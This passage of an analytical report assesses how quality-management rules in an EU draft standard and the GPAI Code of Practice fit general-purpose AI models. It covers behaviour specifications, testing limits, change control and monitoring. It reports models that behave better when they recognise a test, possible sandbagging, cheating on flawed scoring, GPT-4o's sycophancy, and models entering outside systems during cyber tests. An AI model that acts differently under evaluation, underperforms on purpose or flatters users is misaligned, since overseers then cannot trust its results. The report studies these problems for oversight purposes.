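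### The behaviour specification as a design requirement

A more ambitious reply is that developers already write requirements that do not depend on the task. Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, set out how a model should behave. A rule such as "do not present a guess as a fact" applies whether the user asks about tax or astronomy.

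Measure 7.1 of the Code's safety chapter requires a document of this kind. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), developers that sign the chapter must report:

- the principles the model should follow
- how it should prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
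- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's conversation begins.

Developers also use these documents much as a manufacturer uses requirements. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. This conflicted with the behaviour OpenAI intended. In quality management terms, OpenAI found a nonconformity and corrected it.

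The Code does not state how detailed the specification must be. Chan argues that the specification is meant to help the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards are appropriate, so it needs detail wherever detail could significantly affect systemic risk. For example, a rule against helping people obtain biological or chemical weapons does not specify whether the model may give general facts about them. Forbidding general facts as well would make the rule clear while keeping it short.

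On this reading, the Code is less demanding than clause 8.3.2.1.2 of the draft standard, which requires completeness. A specification could satisfy the Code without covering accuracy in everyday tasks, and it could also omit something important by mistake. Chan notes that an earlier version of Claude's constitution had no principles on how autonomously the model should act, which could affect the risk of losing control of it.

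The draft also requires the whole set of requirements to be complete and unambiguous, which is difficult for an open-ended product. "Be honest" covers almost every conversation but leaves a lot to interpretation. "Generated code should run without syntax errors" is much clearer, but a developer would need very many such rules to cover everything a model does, and the rules would be more likely to conflict as their number grew.

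### Stress-testing through models' behaviour

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for these problems in published specifications by studying how models behave when two values conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and used language models to write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers added versions in which the user leans towards one of the values, which produced over 410,000 requests, and selected a varied set of 300,000.

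Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). The researchers used an automated process to score all twelve answers against that scale and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. On more than 70,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially.

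Models from different companies could answer differently simply because their developers want different things. The researchers therefore also compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own Model Spec. Three models from different companies rated each answer's compliance, and the majority decided. An answer failed if they rated it non-compliant or could not tell.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models passed | All five models failed |
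|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and none complies with the specification, the specification may not allow a compliant answer. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found contradictions. For example, the Model Spec required models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricted dangerous information. When a risky request could have come from a genuine researcher, a model broke one of these rules whether it answered or refused.

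They also found gaps in the Model Spec. When one user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, and the judges accepted every answer. Some models also suggested lawful ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the Model Spec gave no basis for preferring the more helpful answers.

The judges often disagreed about what the rules meant. On average, two judges agreed on about 72% of answers, compared with the 52% or so expected if they had flagged answers at random at the same overall rates. This gives a Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, of (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the model's curriculum because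 everything in it was true, and another rejected it because of what it left out.

These results are good evidence that the 2025 text was ambiguous, but they do not show how often the problems arise in normal use, because the researchers designed the requests to force a conflict. All five models could also fail for another reason, such as a shared flaw in their training. Because the judges were language models, some of their disagreement may reflect their own limitations, although the researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most to different readings of the rules.

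### Contradictions in the text

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, avoided some of these difficulties by examining the text directly. They divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, recording when each applies and what behaviour it requires. The Model Spec has five levels of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones, so the researchers looked only for conflicts between rules at the same level.

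A set of 405 rules contains 81,810 possible pairs. The researchers reduced the work by sorting related rules into 32 groups, then had the model Claude Opus 5 search each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a specific situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolved the conflict. This produced 13 candidates. Two reviewers checked each one and confirmed five:

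| Subject | One rule | Another rule | Situation in which they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal omissions | Obey applicable local law | Tell users when the law has caused an omission | A local law requires the omission and forbids any mention of it |
| Editing code | Change only what the user asked to change | Code meant for use should run without syntax errors | A user wants comments added to faulty code, and only the code returned |
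| Fiction | State clearly that violations of fundamental rights are wrong | Do not impose an objective viewpoint on creative work | A user wants a fictional monologue in favour of legal slavery |
| Output for other software | Follow the instructions without comment | Point out false premises | A developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" |
| Reassurance | Politeness is allowed, to avoid worsening concerns about self-image | Do not flatter users | A parent who has put a child at risk asks to hear that she is not a bad mother |

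The last case may not be a conflict, because its first rule only permits polite reassurance, and a model that withholds reassurance breaks neither rule. The other four look more like real conflicts, although the rule about rights violations was arguably never meant for fiction. The researchers reported all five to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively and began discussing them internally.

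Four or five conflicts are few for a document of this size, but the true number could be higher. The method compares pairs of rules within a group, so it could miss conflicts between rules in different groups, or conflicts that arise only when three rules apply together. None of the confirmed conflicts involved the 190 rules at the highest level, which users and customers cannot override.

Under clause 8.3.2.1.2 of the draft standard, even one conflict between requirements is a nonconformity. The Code is less strict. Its Measure 7.1 requires developers to state how the model should prioritise principles and instructions, which implies that conflicts will occur. Chan argues that developers need to address only conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk, because documenting every possible conflict would be extremely burdensome. The conflicts over code comments and translation would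 almost certainly not qualify. On Chan's reading, the Model Spec could therefore meet the Code's requirement but not the draft standard's.

The audit also suggests that the burden is smaller than it looks. The search for conflicts cost about $56, and developers could repeat it for each new version. When a model was simply given the whole document and asked for contradictions, reviewers rejected all 16 that it reported. But the more structured method found faulty requirements while they were still easy to correct, as a design review is supposed to do.

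According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), a developer that does not resolve a conflict between principles leaves much of the choice between them to the people who rate the model's answers and to the training algorithms. In a fracture company, management would make that choice and record it.

Design control also needs a documented link between the requirements and the product. Clause 9.1.1 of the draft requires a provider to be able to connect each version of its system to the relevant documentation. Xie and colleagues point out that OpenAI updates its Model Spec and its models on separate schedules, and that it is unknown which version of the Model Spec was used to train a given model. OpenAI may have this information internally, but a downstream provider could not rely on the published text as the specification for the model it is buying.

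### Parts developed for assumed conditions

The Lyon firm cannot tell from a behaviour specification whether a model is suitable for scoring CVs. The car industry has a method for a similar problem. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", meaning a part not designed for any particular vehicle.

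A chipmaker, for example, may not know which cars will use its new processor. It assumes a likely use, such as power steering, and writes down the safety requirements it expects the carmaker to have. It also states conditions, such as the car having a separate circuit to restart the processor if it stops responding. The carmaker must then confirm that these assumptions hold for its vehicle. If one does not, the carmaker or the chipmaker must change something, or they must show that the difference does not affect safety.

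A model developer could do the same. For use in recruitment, it might assume that each CV is in one of twelve languages, that the downstream provider removes hidden instructions from the CVs, and that a person reviews every rejection. It could design the model for those conditions, test it under them, and publish the results. The Lyon firm would check whether its tool meets the conditions and test whatever the developer's tests did not cover. Each company would be responsible for the facts it knows best, and nobody would have to invent a single purpose for the whole model.

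Existing rules contain parts of this arrangement. Clause 9.2 of the draft standard requires a provider to have procedures for ensuring that suppliers' components meet its requirements, and to decide how it will check them. IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software, has a comparable rule. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, a manufacturer must assess the safety of any ready-made software it uses, and do more analysis and testing of its own if the supplier does not provide adequate documentation. On the developer's side, the European Commission's chapter applies to models, not systems, but its second recital says that risk assessment should consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software into which others may integrate the model.

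The comparison with car parts has limits. A processor has a known set of functions, so its maker can say with some confidence which conditions matter. A model may respond differently to a small change in its instructions, and the developer may not realise that a condition matters until a customer has a problem. The developer would also need a separate set of assumptions for each important use, so it would again have a short list of supported uses, with all others left uncovered.

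The method also depends on a buyer that wants a safe product and can check the assumptions. If a developer offers a chatbot directly to the public, there is no company in between to check them, so the developer has to do it. The method offers little protection against a customer who wants to use the model for fraud, or someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards.

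## Can testing show that an open-ended model meets its requirements?

In a quality management system, a developer has to show that its model meets the written requirements, and most of the evidence comes from tests. The fracture company could learn a lot from a few thousand X-rays with known answers. Tests of a general-purpose model also find faults, some serious, but a test that finds none is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave after release.

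### Planned tests and open-ended tests

Clause 8.4 of CEN-CENELEC's draft requires a provider's test plans to cover both the intended purpose and the misuse the provider has identified, and to describe the test conditions so that someone else can repeat the test. The limits for accepting a result are part of the plan, so the provider should have them before it sees any results, though the draft does not say when to set them. The provider must finish validation before release, and must validate again before releasing any modification, even a small one.

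To check its 95% requirement, the fracture company might plan to run 5,000 wrist X-rays from twelve hospitals through its software.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires reproducible evaluations. Its Measure 3.2 adds open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of its abilities. The measure covers only systemic risks, so it doesn't require a developer to explore how well its model summarises contracts.

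Open-ended testing is hard to fit into the kind of plan that clause 8.4 requires. A developer cannot set an acceptance limit for a behaviour nobody has thought of, and a second team of testers may find different faults from the first. However, a developer can turn each discovery into a planned test. For example, OpenAI checks whether GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) that testers found earlier.

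The draft does not require a numerical limit, so a developer's requirement could be, for example, that a qualified team cannot get the model to give instructions for a nerve agent in 20 working days of trying. The Code's safety chapter gives at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Developers do not always publish the limits they test against. To assess biological risk, Anthropic had teams work on research problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result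 would have changed it, which a test plan under clause 8.4 would have to specify.

### What 10,000 clean tests can show

If a model fails in a share *p* of its uses, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. For large *n*, that is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

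A developer that runs 10,000 tests and sees no failure can therefore put the upper bound at about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, that still allows up to 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show it. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

How much this matters depends on the failure. Three hundred thousand clumsy translations a day may be tolerable, but as many sets of usable instructions for a weapon would not be. Six days after the model's release, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. The card now states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

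The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), says that one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, designed to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. If all the variants of a scenario pass or fail together, 10,000 such tests provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 63% even if the model passes them all.

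The bound also applies only to uses like those in the tests. The fracture company can collect X-rays from the kinds of hospital that will buy its software. The developer of a general-purpose model can sample conversations with its previous model, but people will use a better model in new ways, and downstream providers will add instructions, documents and tools that the developer has never seen. If only 5% of real use is of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails in 1% of those uses, it will fail 500,000 times a day even if it passed every test.

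Good results on standard tests may also be weak evidence that a model can do practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Testing is also difficult because people who want a model to fail do not choose their requests at random. If a model fails on 3 in 10,000 attempts, someone who automates 10,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the prompt that worked. For misuse, the developer needs to know how hard it is to find a failure, which an average failure rate does not measure.

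### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that closely copies real use may mislead if the model can distinguish the two and behaves differently when tested. Researchers call this ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from live use. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Given one random test transcript and one random real one, the models scored the test higher between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

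The researchers asked the models directly, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. They also show only that models can recognise tests, while a developer needs to know how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single task and a few days' work, and the blogger calls them tentative. Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated on most of the blogger's purpose-built traps, but it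 later cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method.

Anthropic tried a different method on Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had little effect on other evaluations. Anthropic inferred that the model might assist misuse more often in real use than in tests. It also suggested that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the model would show the same caution in real use.

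Other research has found smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested. That finding covers only cases where a model says it recognizes a test, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 does not always say so when it does.

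Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5.2 recognised tests without saying so. A judge model scored readings of the model's internal state and classified 43% of the audit transcripts as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers of the system card cannot correct the other results for evaluation awareness.

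Some evaluators have refused to draw conclusions from such tests. Anthropic did not publish full results from the three scenarios it used on Haiku 4.5, because the model often said it recognised them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason. Under clause 8.4, a provider in that position would have a reproducible test and a result within its limits, but could not tell from that result whether the model was acceptable.

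More realistic tests can help. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test scenarios that none of the models they tried could reliably tell from real use. The scenarios varied in details such as how much autonomy the model had and whether it faced replacement. A developer would need equally convincing tests for every other kind of use it wanted to check, and would have to confirm that each more capable model still couldn't reliably tell them from real use.

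### Tests that underestimate capability

A low score on a test for a dangerous ability is reassuring only if the model could not have done better with different prompts, better tools or more time.

In studies of evaluation awareness, a model's measured ability to tell tests from real use depended on the questions it was asked. Earlier researchers picked five questions that worked well with GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. When Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, some models scored up to 8 percentage points higher on the comparison of random pairs. The gap between the best and worst of their 12 models was only 13 points. A tester who kept the original questions could have wrongly concluded that a model lacked the ability, when the questions were badly chosen for it.

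Practical problems can also lower a score. In Anthropic's biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, the teams reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, though not necessarily with the model itself. Someone with better tools might have got further. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its evidence, the possibility that the company's models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

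The Code's safety chapter deals with this problem much more fully than CEN-CENELEC's draft. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the people likely to misuse it could, for instance by giving it tools, adjusting its prompts or training it further. They must have suitable access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make the model look weaker than it is. When the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must also leave a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.

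The Code does not specify how wide that margin should be, and the developer has no simple way to calculate it. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but if the testers fail to bring the ability out, the model may still have it. Their failure becomes more convincing evidence that the ability is absent as more skilled teams try and fail, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of failed attempts as they could from 10,000 random tests.

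### Scores that depend on the set-up

Two competent teams can test the same model and report different scores because they set up the test differently. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, Anthropic reported 83.73% for Claude Opus 4.6 working as a single agent and 86.57% for the same model working as several agents together. The multi-agent set-up gave about 17% fewer wrong answers.

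Both figures are corrected scores, because Anthropic found that some correct answers came from unintended solutions. For the single agent, it counted three more of these answers as wrong. For the group, it removed the leaked answers and reran 11 questions, of which the agents still got eight right. The corrections changed each score by only 0.24 percentage points, but Anthropic had to choose the rule for making them after seeing the results.

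A model's safeguards can complicate scoring. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request, some evaluators scored it as a failure, while others let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. In Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared only in a separate log, so an evaluator who did not check it could credit Fable 5 with the older model's answers. Scores that include those answers reflect what a customer would get, but not what Fable 5 can do by itself.

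The choice of comparison data can also matter. Li and colleagues found that all the judging models were less likely to mistake a real conversation for a test if a Claude model had written it. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none.

Clause 8.4 helps because a plan that fixes the number of agents, the treatment of refusals and the source of the data lets another team repeat the test. But repeating the test under the same conditions does not show that the score would hold under others. The Lyon firm sends its own instructions with each CV, so it would still have to run its own tests even if the model's developer gave it a reproducible score.

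### Comparison with medicines and software

Makers of other complex products also release them after incomplete testing. A small program that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has about 18 billion billion possible input combinations, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to check them all. If none of the 3,000 patients in a medicine's trials has a particular side effect, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million patients.

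Drug companies and software firms address risks that testing doesn't rule out by limiting who may use a product and for what, releasing it gradually, and watching for problems. It would be unreasonable to require AI developers to prove safety by testing alone when drug companies don't have to. AI developers already use some of these measures, which work better for some failures than for others.

Limits on use can keep dangerous abilities away from most people. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The developer then has to show that Fable's safeguards withstand people trying to get past them, and an average failure rate is least useful for this kind of test.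 A doctor also usually decides whether a medicine suits a patient, but nobody makes that decision for users of a public chatbot.

Staged release partly solves the problem of unrealistic tests, because the evidence comes from real use. The Code's safety chapter gives it as an example of a safety measure, with access expanding as monitoring results come in. If a developer first offered a model to 1% of its users, they might use it 10 million times a day. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, the model would fail 3,000 times on the first day. If users reported only one failure in a hundred, the developer would have 30 reports to investigate. It could fix the fault or withdraw the model before the other 99% of users had it, provided it had not already published the model for download.

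This works for failures that are frequent, noticeable and reversible. It would not have caught the gap between men and women in the Lyon firm's tool, because no single applicant could see it. It is also a poor way to discover that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, since the first report might come after an attack.

A medicine also stays the same for years, so evidence about its safety accumulates, but evidence about an AI system can go out of date quickly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and its software and people change how they use it. They propose listing the conditions under which each finding holds, and having the finding expire automatically when those conditions change.

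For the most severe risks, developers therefore rely more on pre-release evidence, despite its weaknesses, and may have to revise their conclusions later. After models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

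## Do change control and post-market monitoring fit models that keep changing?

A test result applies to the version that a developer tested, and developers keep changing their models after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT. In quality management, makers use change control to review, test and approve changes to a product, and post-market monitoring to learn how the product behaves once people are using it.

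Change control suits general-purpose models better than design control does, because a developer can compare a new version with the old one without specifying what the model is for. Post-market monitoring is harder, because customers use the model in products and places the developer cannot observe.

### Planned and unintended changes

Clause 9.3 of CEN-CENELEC's draft covers both planned and unintended changes. For the pump maker, switching to a new motor is a planned change, while a supplier using a different rubber for the seals without telling the company causes an unintended one. The provider needs procedures to find, record and review both kinds. It must act if a change makes the system worse, introduces a risk that the provider has not documented and accepted, or reveals a gap in its monitoring.

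The provider also has to work out whether a change is a substantial modification, because the Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system that has been substantially modified.

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by assessing some changes in advance. The fracture company might plan to retrain its software every quarter on new X-rays from the same hospitals. Its documentation would describe the expected effect, the data, the tests and the limits for accepting each update, such as finding at least 95% of fractures. It could also explain how planned changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be. The draft makes both the advance assessment and this documentation optional.

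The definition of a substantial modification depends on a system's compliance and intended purpose, so it is of little use for a general-purpose model. If the model's purpose is to help people with tasks, hardly any update alters that purpose, and an update can affect compliance only if someone has first written requirements for the model. The developer can still ask whether a change introduces a risk that nobody has documented and accepted, because that question does not depend on a stated purpose.

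### Weights, prompts, tools and computing

A developer has at least four ways to change how a model behaves. The most obvious is to change its weights, the numbers set during training.

| Change | What can stay the same | What the review has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, after further training | The model's name and interface | Whether any behaviour has got worse, including behaviour that the training was not meant to affect |
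| New system prompt | The weights | Whether the new instructions affect conversations on other subjects |
| New tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code | The weights and most of the prompt | What harm the model could do by acting, when before it could only write |
| More computing at run time, so that the model can reason for longer | The weights, the prompt and the tools | Whether the model can now do something dangerous that it failed to do in earlier tests |

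The draft recommends linking each version of a system to the versions of its components, such as the AI model and the datasets. For a general-purpose model, that record would also have to include the prompt, the tools and the run-time settings, because a developer that gives a new version number only to new weights would miss changes to these. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists further training, new tools and more run-time computing as examples of material changes. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must reassess the systemic risks before releasing it.

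New weights are the hardest kind of change to review. An engineer who changes a pump's motor can be fairly sure that the display will work as before. But training adjusts a very large number of weights at once, so the developer can't rule out effects on unrelated behaviour and has to repeat all its tests.

Comparing two versions of a model works well for detecting common faults. If the old version flatters users in 500 of 10,000 test conversations and the new one does so in 800, chance would almost never produce so large a difference. But the same tests would most likely miss a rare failure whose rate doubled from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations.

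Advance assessment could work for routine updates if the developer set the tests and limits beforehand. The developer would need to compare each update with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version, because twenty updates that each lowered a score by half a point, an acceptable drop on its own, would together lower it by ten points. A new training method or a large jump in capability would still need a full review.

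### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several training changes, including ways to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

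OpenAI did review the combined model. Results from the standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong.

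The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Verification is the procedure most likely to have caught the sycophancy. If OpenAI had treated the Model Spec as a set of requirements, its rule against sycophancy would have needed a test with a pass threshold. Change review alone would probably not have been enough, because the update passed OpenAI's existing review. A larger user trial would not have helped either, because people tend to like agreeable answers. It would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model without showing that it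 flattered them.

The draft would not have required such a test, because it defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements and the AI Act does not limit how much a chatbot may flatter its users. For the test to be required, a developer would have to make its own behaviour specification binding.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the measurements look good. The second change is probably more valuable, because the next fault may also be one nobody has written a test for.

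### The change to Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot on the social network X. According to a statement from its developer xAI, quoted by VentureBeat, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began giving answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorised and that someone had circumvented its code review process for prompts. It reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

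The change never went through the process that includes testing, so more testing would not have prevented this. xAI needed a technical control to stop any one person from deploying a new prompt. Software could also have compared the live prompt with the approved copy every few minutes and alerted someone if they differed. Clause 9.3.2 of the draft supports the second measure because it requires procedures to identify changes "whether intended or unintended". It does not mention access controls, so a provider might think a written rule is enough, but xAI already had a review process and someone bypassed it.

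xAI promised additional checks and began to publish Grok's prompts. Publication lets outsiders comment on the changes that xAI shows them, but an unauthorised change to the live prompt would not necessarily appear in the published copy.

The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an earlier incident, in February. In July, Grok posted replies containing Nazi references, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the team as tracing this to an update in "an upstream code path". A control on the prompt would not have stopped this fault, because it came in through the code. Clause 9.6.1 requires a provider to ask whether similar failures could occur elsewhere, so after the February or May incident xAI would have had to look for every route by which a change could reach Grok without proper review and testing.

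### Monitoring a product and monitoring a model

Under clause 9.4 of the draft, monitoring begins when a system goes on the market and continues until the system is no longer in use. The provider decides what to measure, taking account of the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and defines what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. A breach can be a single event, a number of events within a period, or a gradual decline in performance. The fracture company might ask hospitals to report each month what share of fractures the software missed, and investigate if that share rose above 5% for two months in a row.

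If the provider cannot monitor a system without its customers' help, it must state in the instructions for use what they should monitor, where this is necessary to reduce a risk. The provider must also use feedback from affected people. For the Lyon firm's tool, these include the applicants, who may not know that software scored them.

Measure 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter is about the model in all its uses, but only as far as systemic risks are concerned. Monitoring has to help the developer judge whether those risks are still acceptable. The measure gives examples of methods, which developers must take into account:

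- collecting feedback from users
- paying outsiders who find flaws, known as a bug bounty
- watching public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model
- analysing logs in ways that protect users' privacy.

The Code also requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market, the reasoning it writes before answering, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not train on their tests without permission. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the developer also may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

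Clause 9.4 has no equivalent. Independent access is particularly useful for an open-ended model, because outsiders will try things that the developer has not considered. The terms of access also matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation organisation METR, using only the report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but made no redactions. Measure 3.5 may not apply to their work, because they did not test a model. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a later arrangement that gives METR's researchers much more to examine.

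Neither approach would reliably find an ordinary fault that affects many products. Measure 3.5 does not require a developer to notice that its model has become worse at reading French CVs. Under clause 9.4, the Lyon firm and every other affected downstream provider might notice, but each would be working separately. OpenAI identified its sycophancy problem within days because the behaviour was common and conspicuous, and because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and gets feedback directly from users.

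### What developers cannot see or recall

The developer of the Lyon firm's model processes every CV but does not know who got an interview. The firm knows the scores, and the employers know whom they hired. Someone has to combine this information to find out whether the tool treats women unfairly. The draft requires providers to consider how far their monitoring relies on customers and suppliers, and the Code asks model developers to tell downstream providers how to report serious incidents. Neither requires a downstream provider to send routine results to the model's developer.

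Some customers also insist that the developer store nothing they send. The developer can still run automated checks while it handles each request and keep only the totals. It might learn from these that refusals have doubled, but it would have no conversations to examine for the cause. This makes serious incidents hard to investigate as the Code requires, with a root cause analysis that includes the model's inputs. The customer can partly solve this by keeping the logs, following instructions like those in clause 9.4.6 on what to record, and agreeing to share the relevant ones after an incident.

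A developer that publishes a model's weights has even less control. Measure 4.2 of the Code requires developers to withdraw or recall a model if necessary to keep systemic risks acceptable. A pump maker can ask the hospitals on its customer list to return its pumps. A developer can remove a file from its website, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded, and it may not know who has them. The draft creates a similar difficulty by requiring providers to be able to trace each version to every business they have supplied it to.

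A developer that has released a model's weights can still watch public forums, test popular modified versions and publish a corrected model, but nobody has to install it. Evidence gathered before release therefore matters more for these models, as does the option of withholding the weights until the developer has seen how people use the model through its own service.

### Reporting serious incidents

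Developers must report sufficiently serious failures to the authorities. The deadlines for these reports are very similar in the draft and in Measure 9.3 of the Code.

| What happened | CEN-CENELEC's draft | The Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
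| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code's extra category reflects a danger specific to capable models, which can carry out an attack or be worth stealing. Under the draft, a break-in counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the harms in the Act's definition.

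After the first report, the Code also requires the developer to send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer must also record any pattern of near misses that may be connected. The draft allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, but sets no deadline for the complete report.

The GPT-4o and Grok failures, as OpenAI and xAI described them, would probably not have required a report under either text unless they had caused someone serious harm. Authorities will therefore not hear about many behavioural faults, and whether anyone corrects them properly depends on the developer's own procedures.

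### A corrective action at Anthropic

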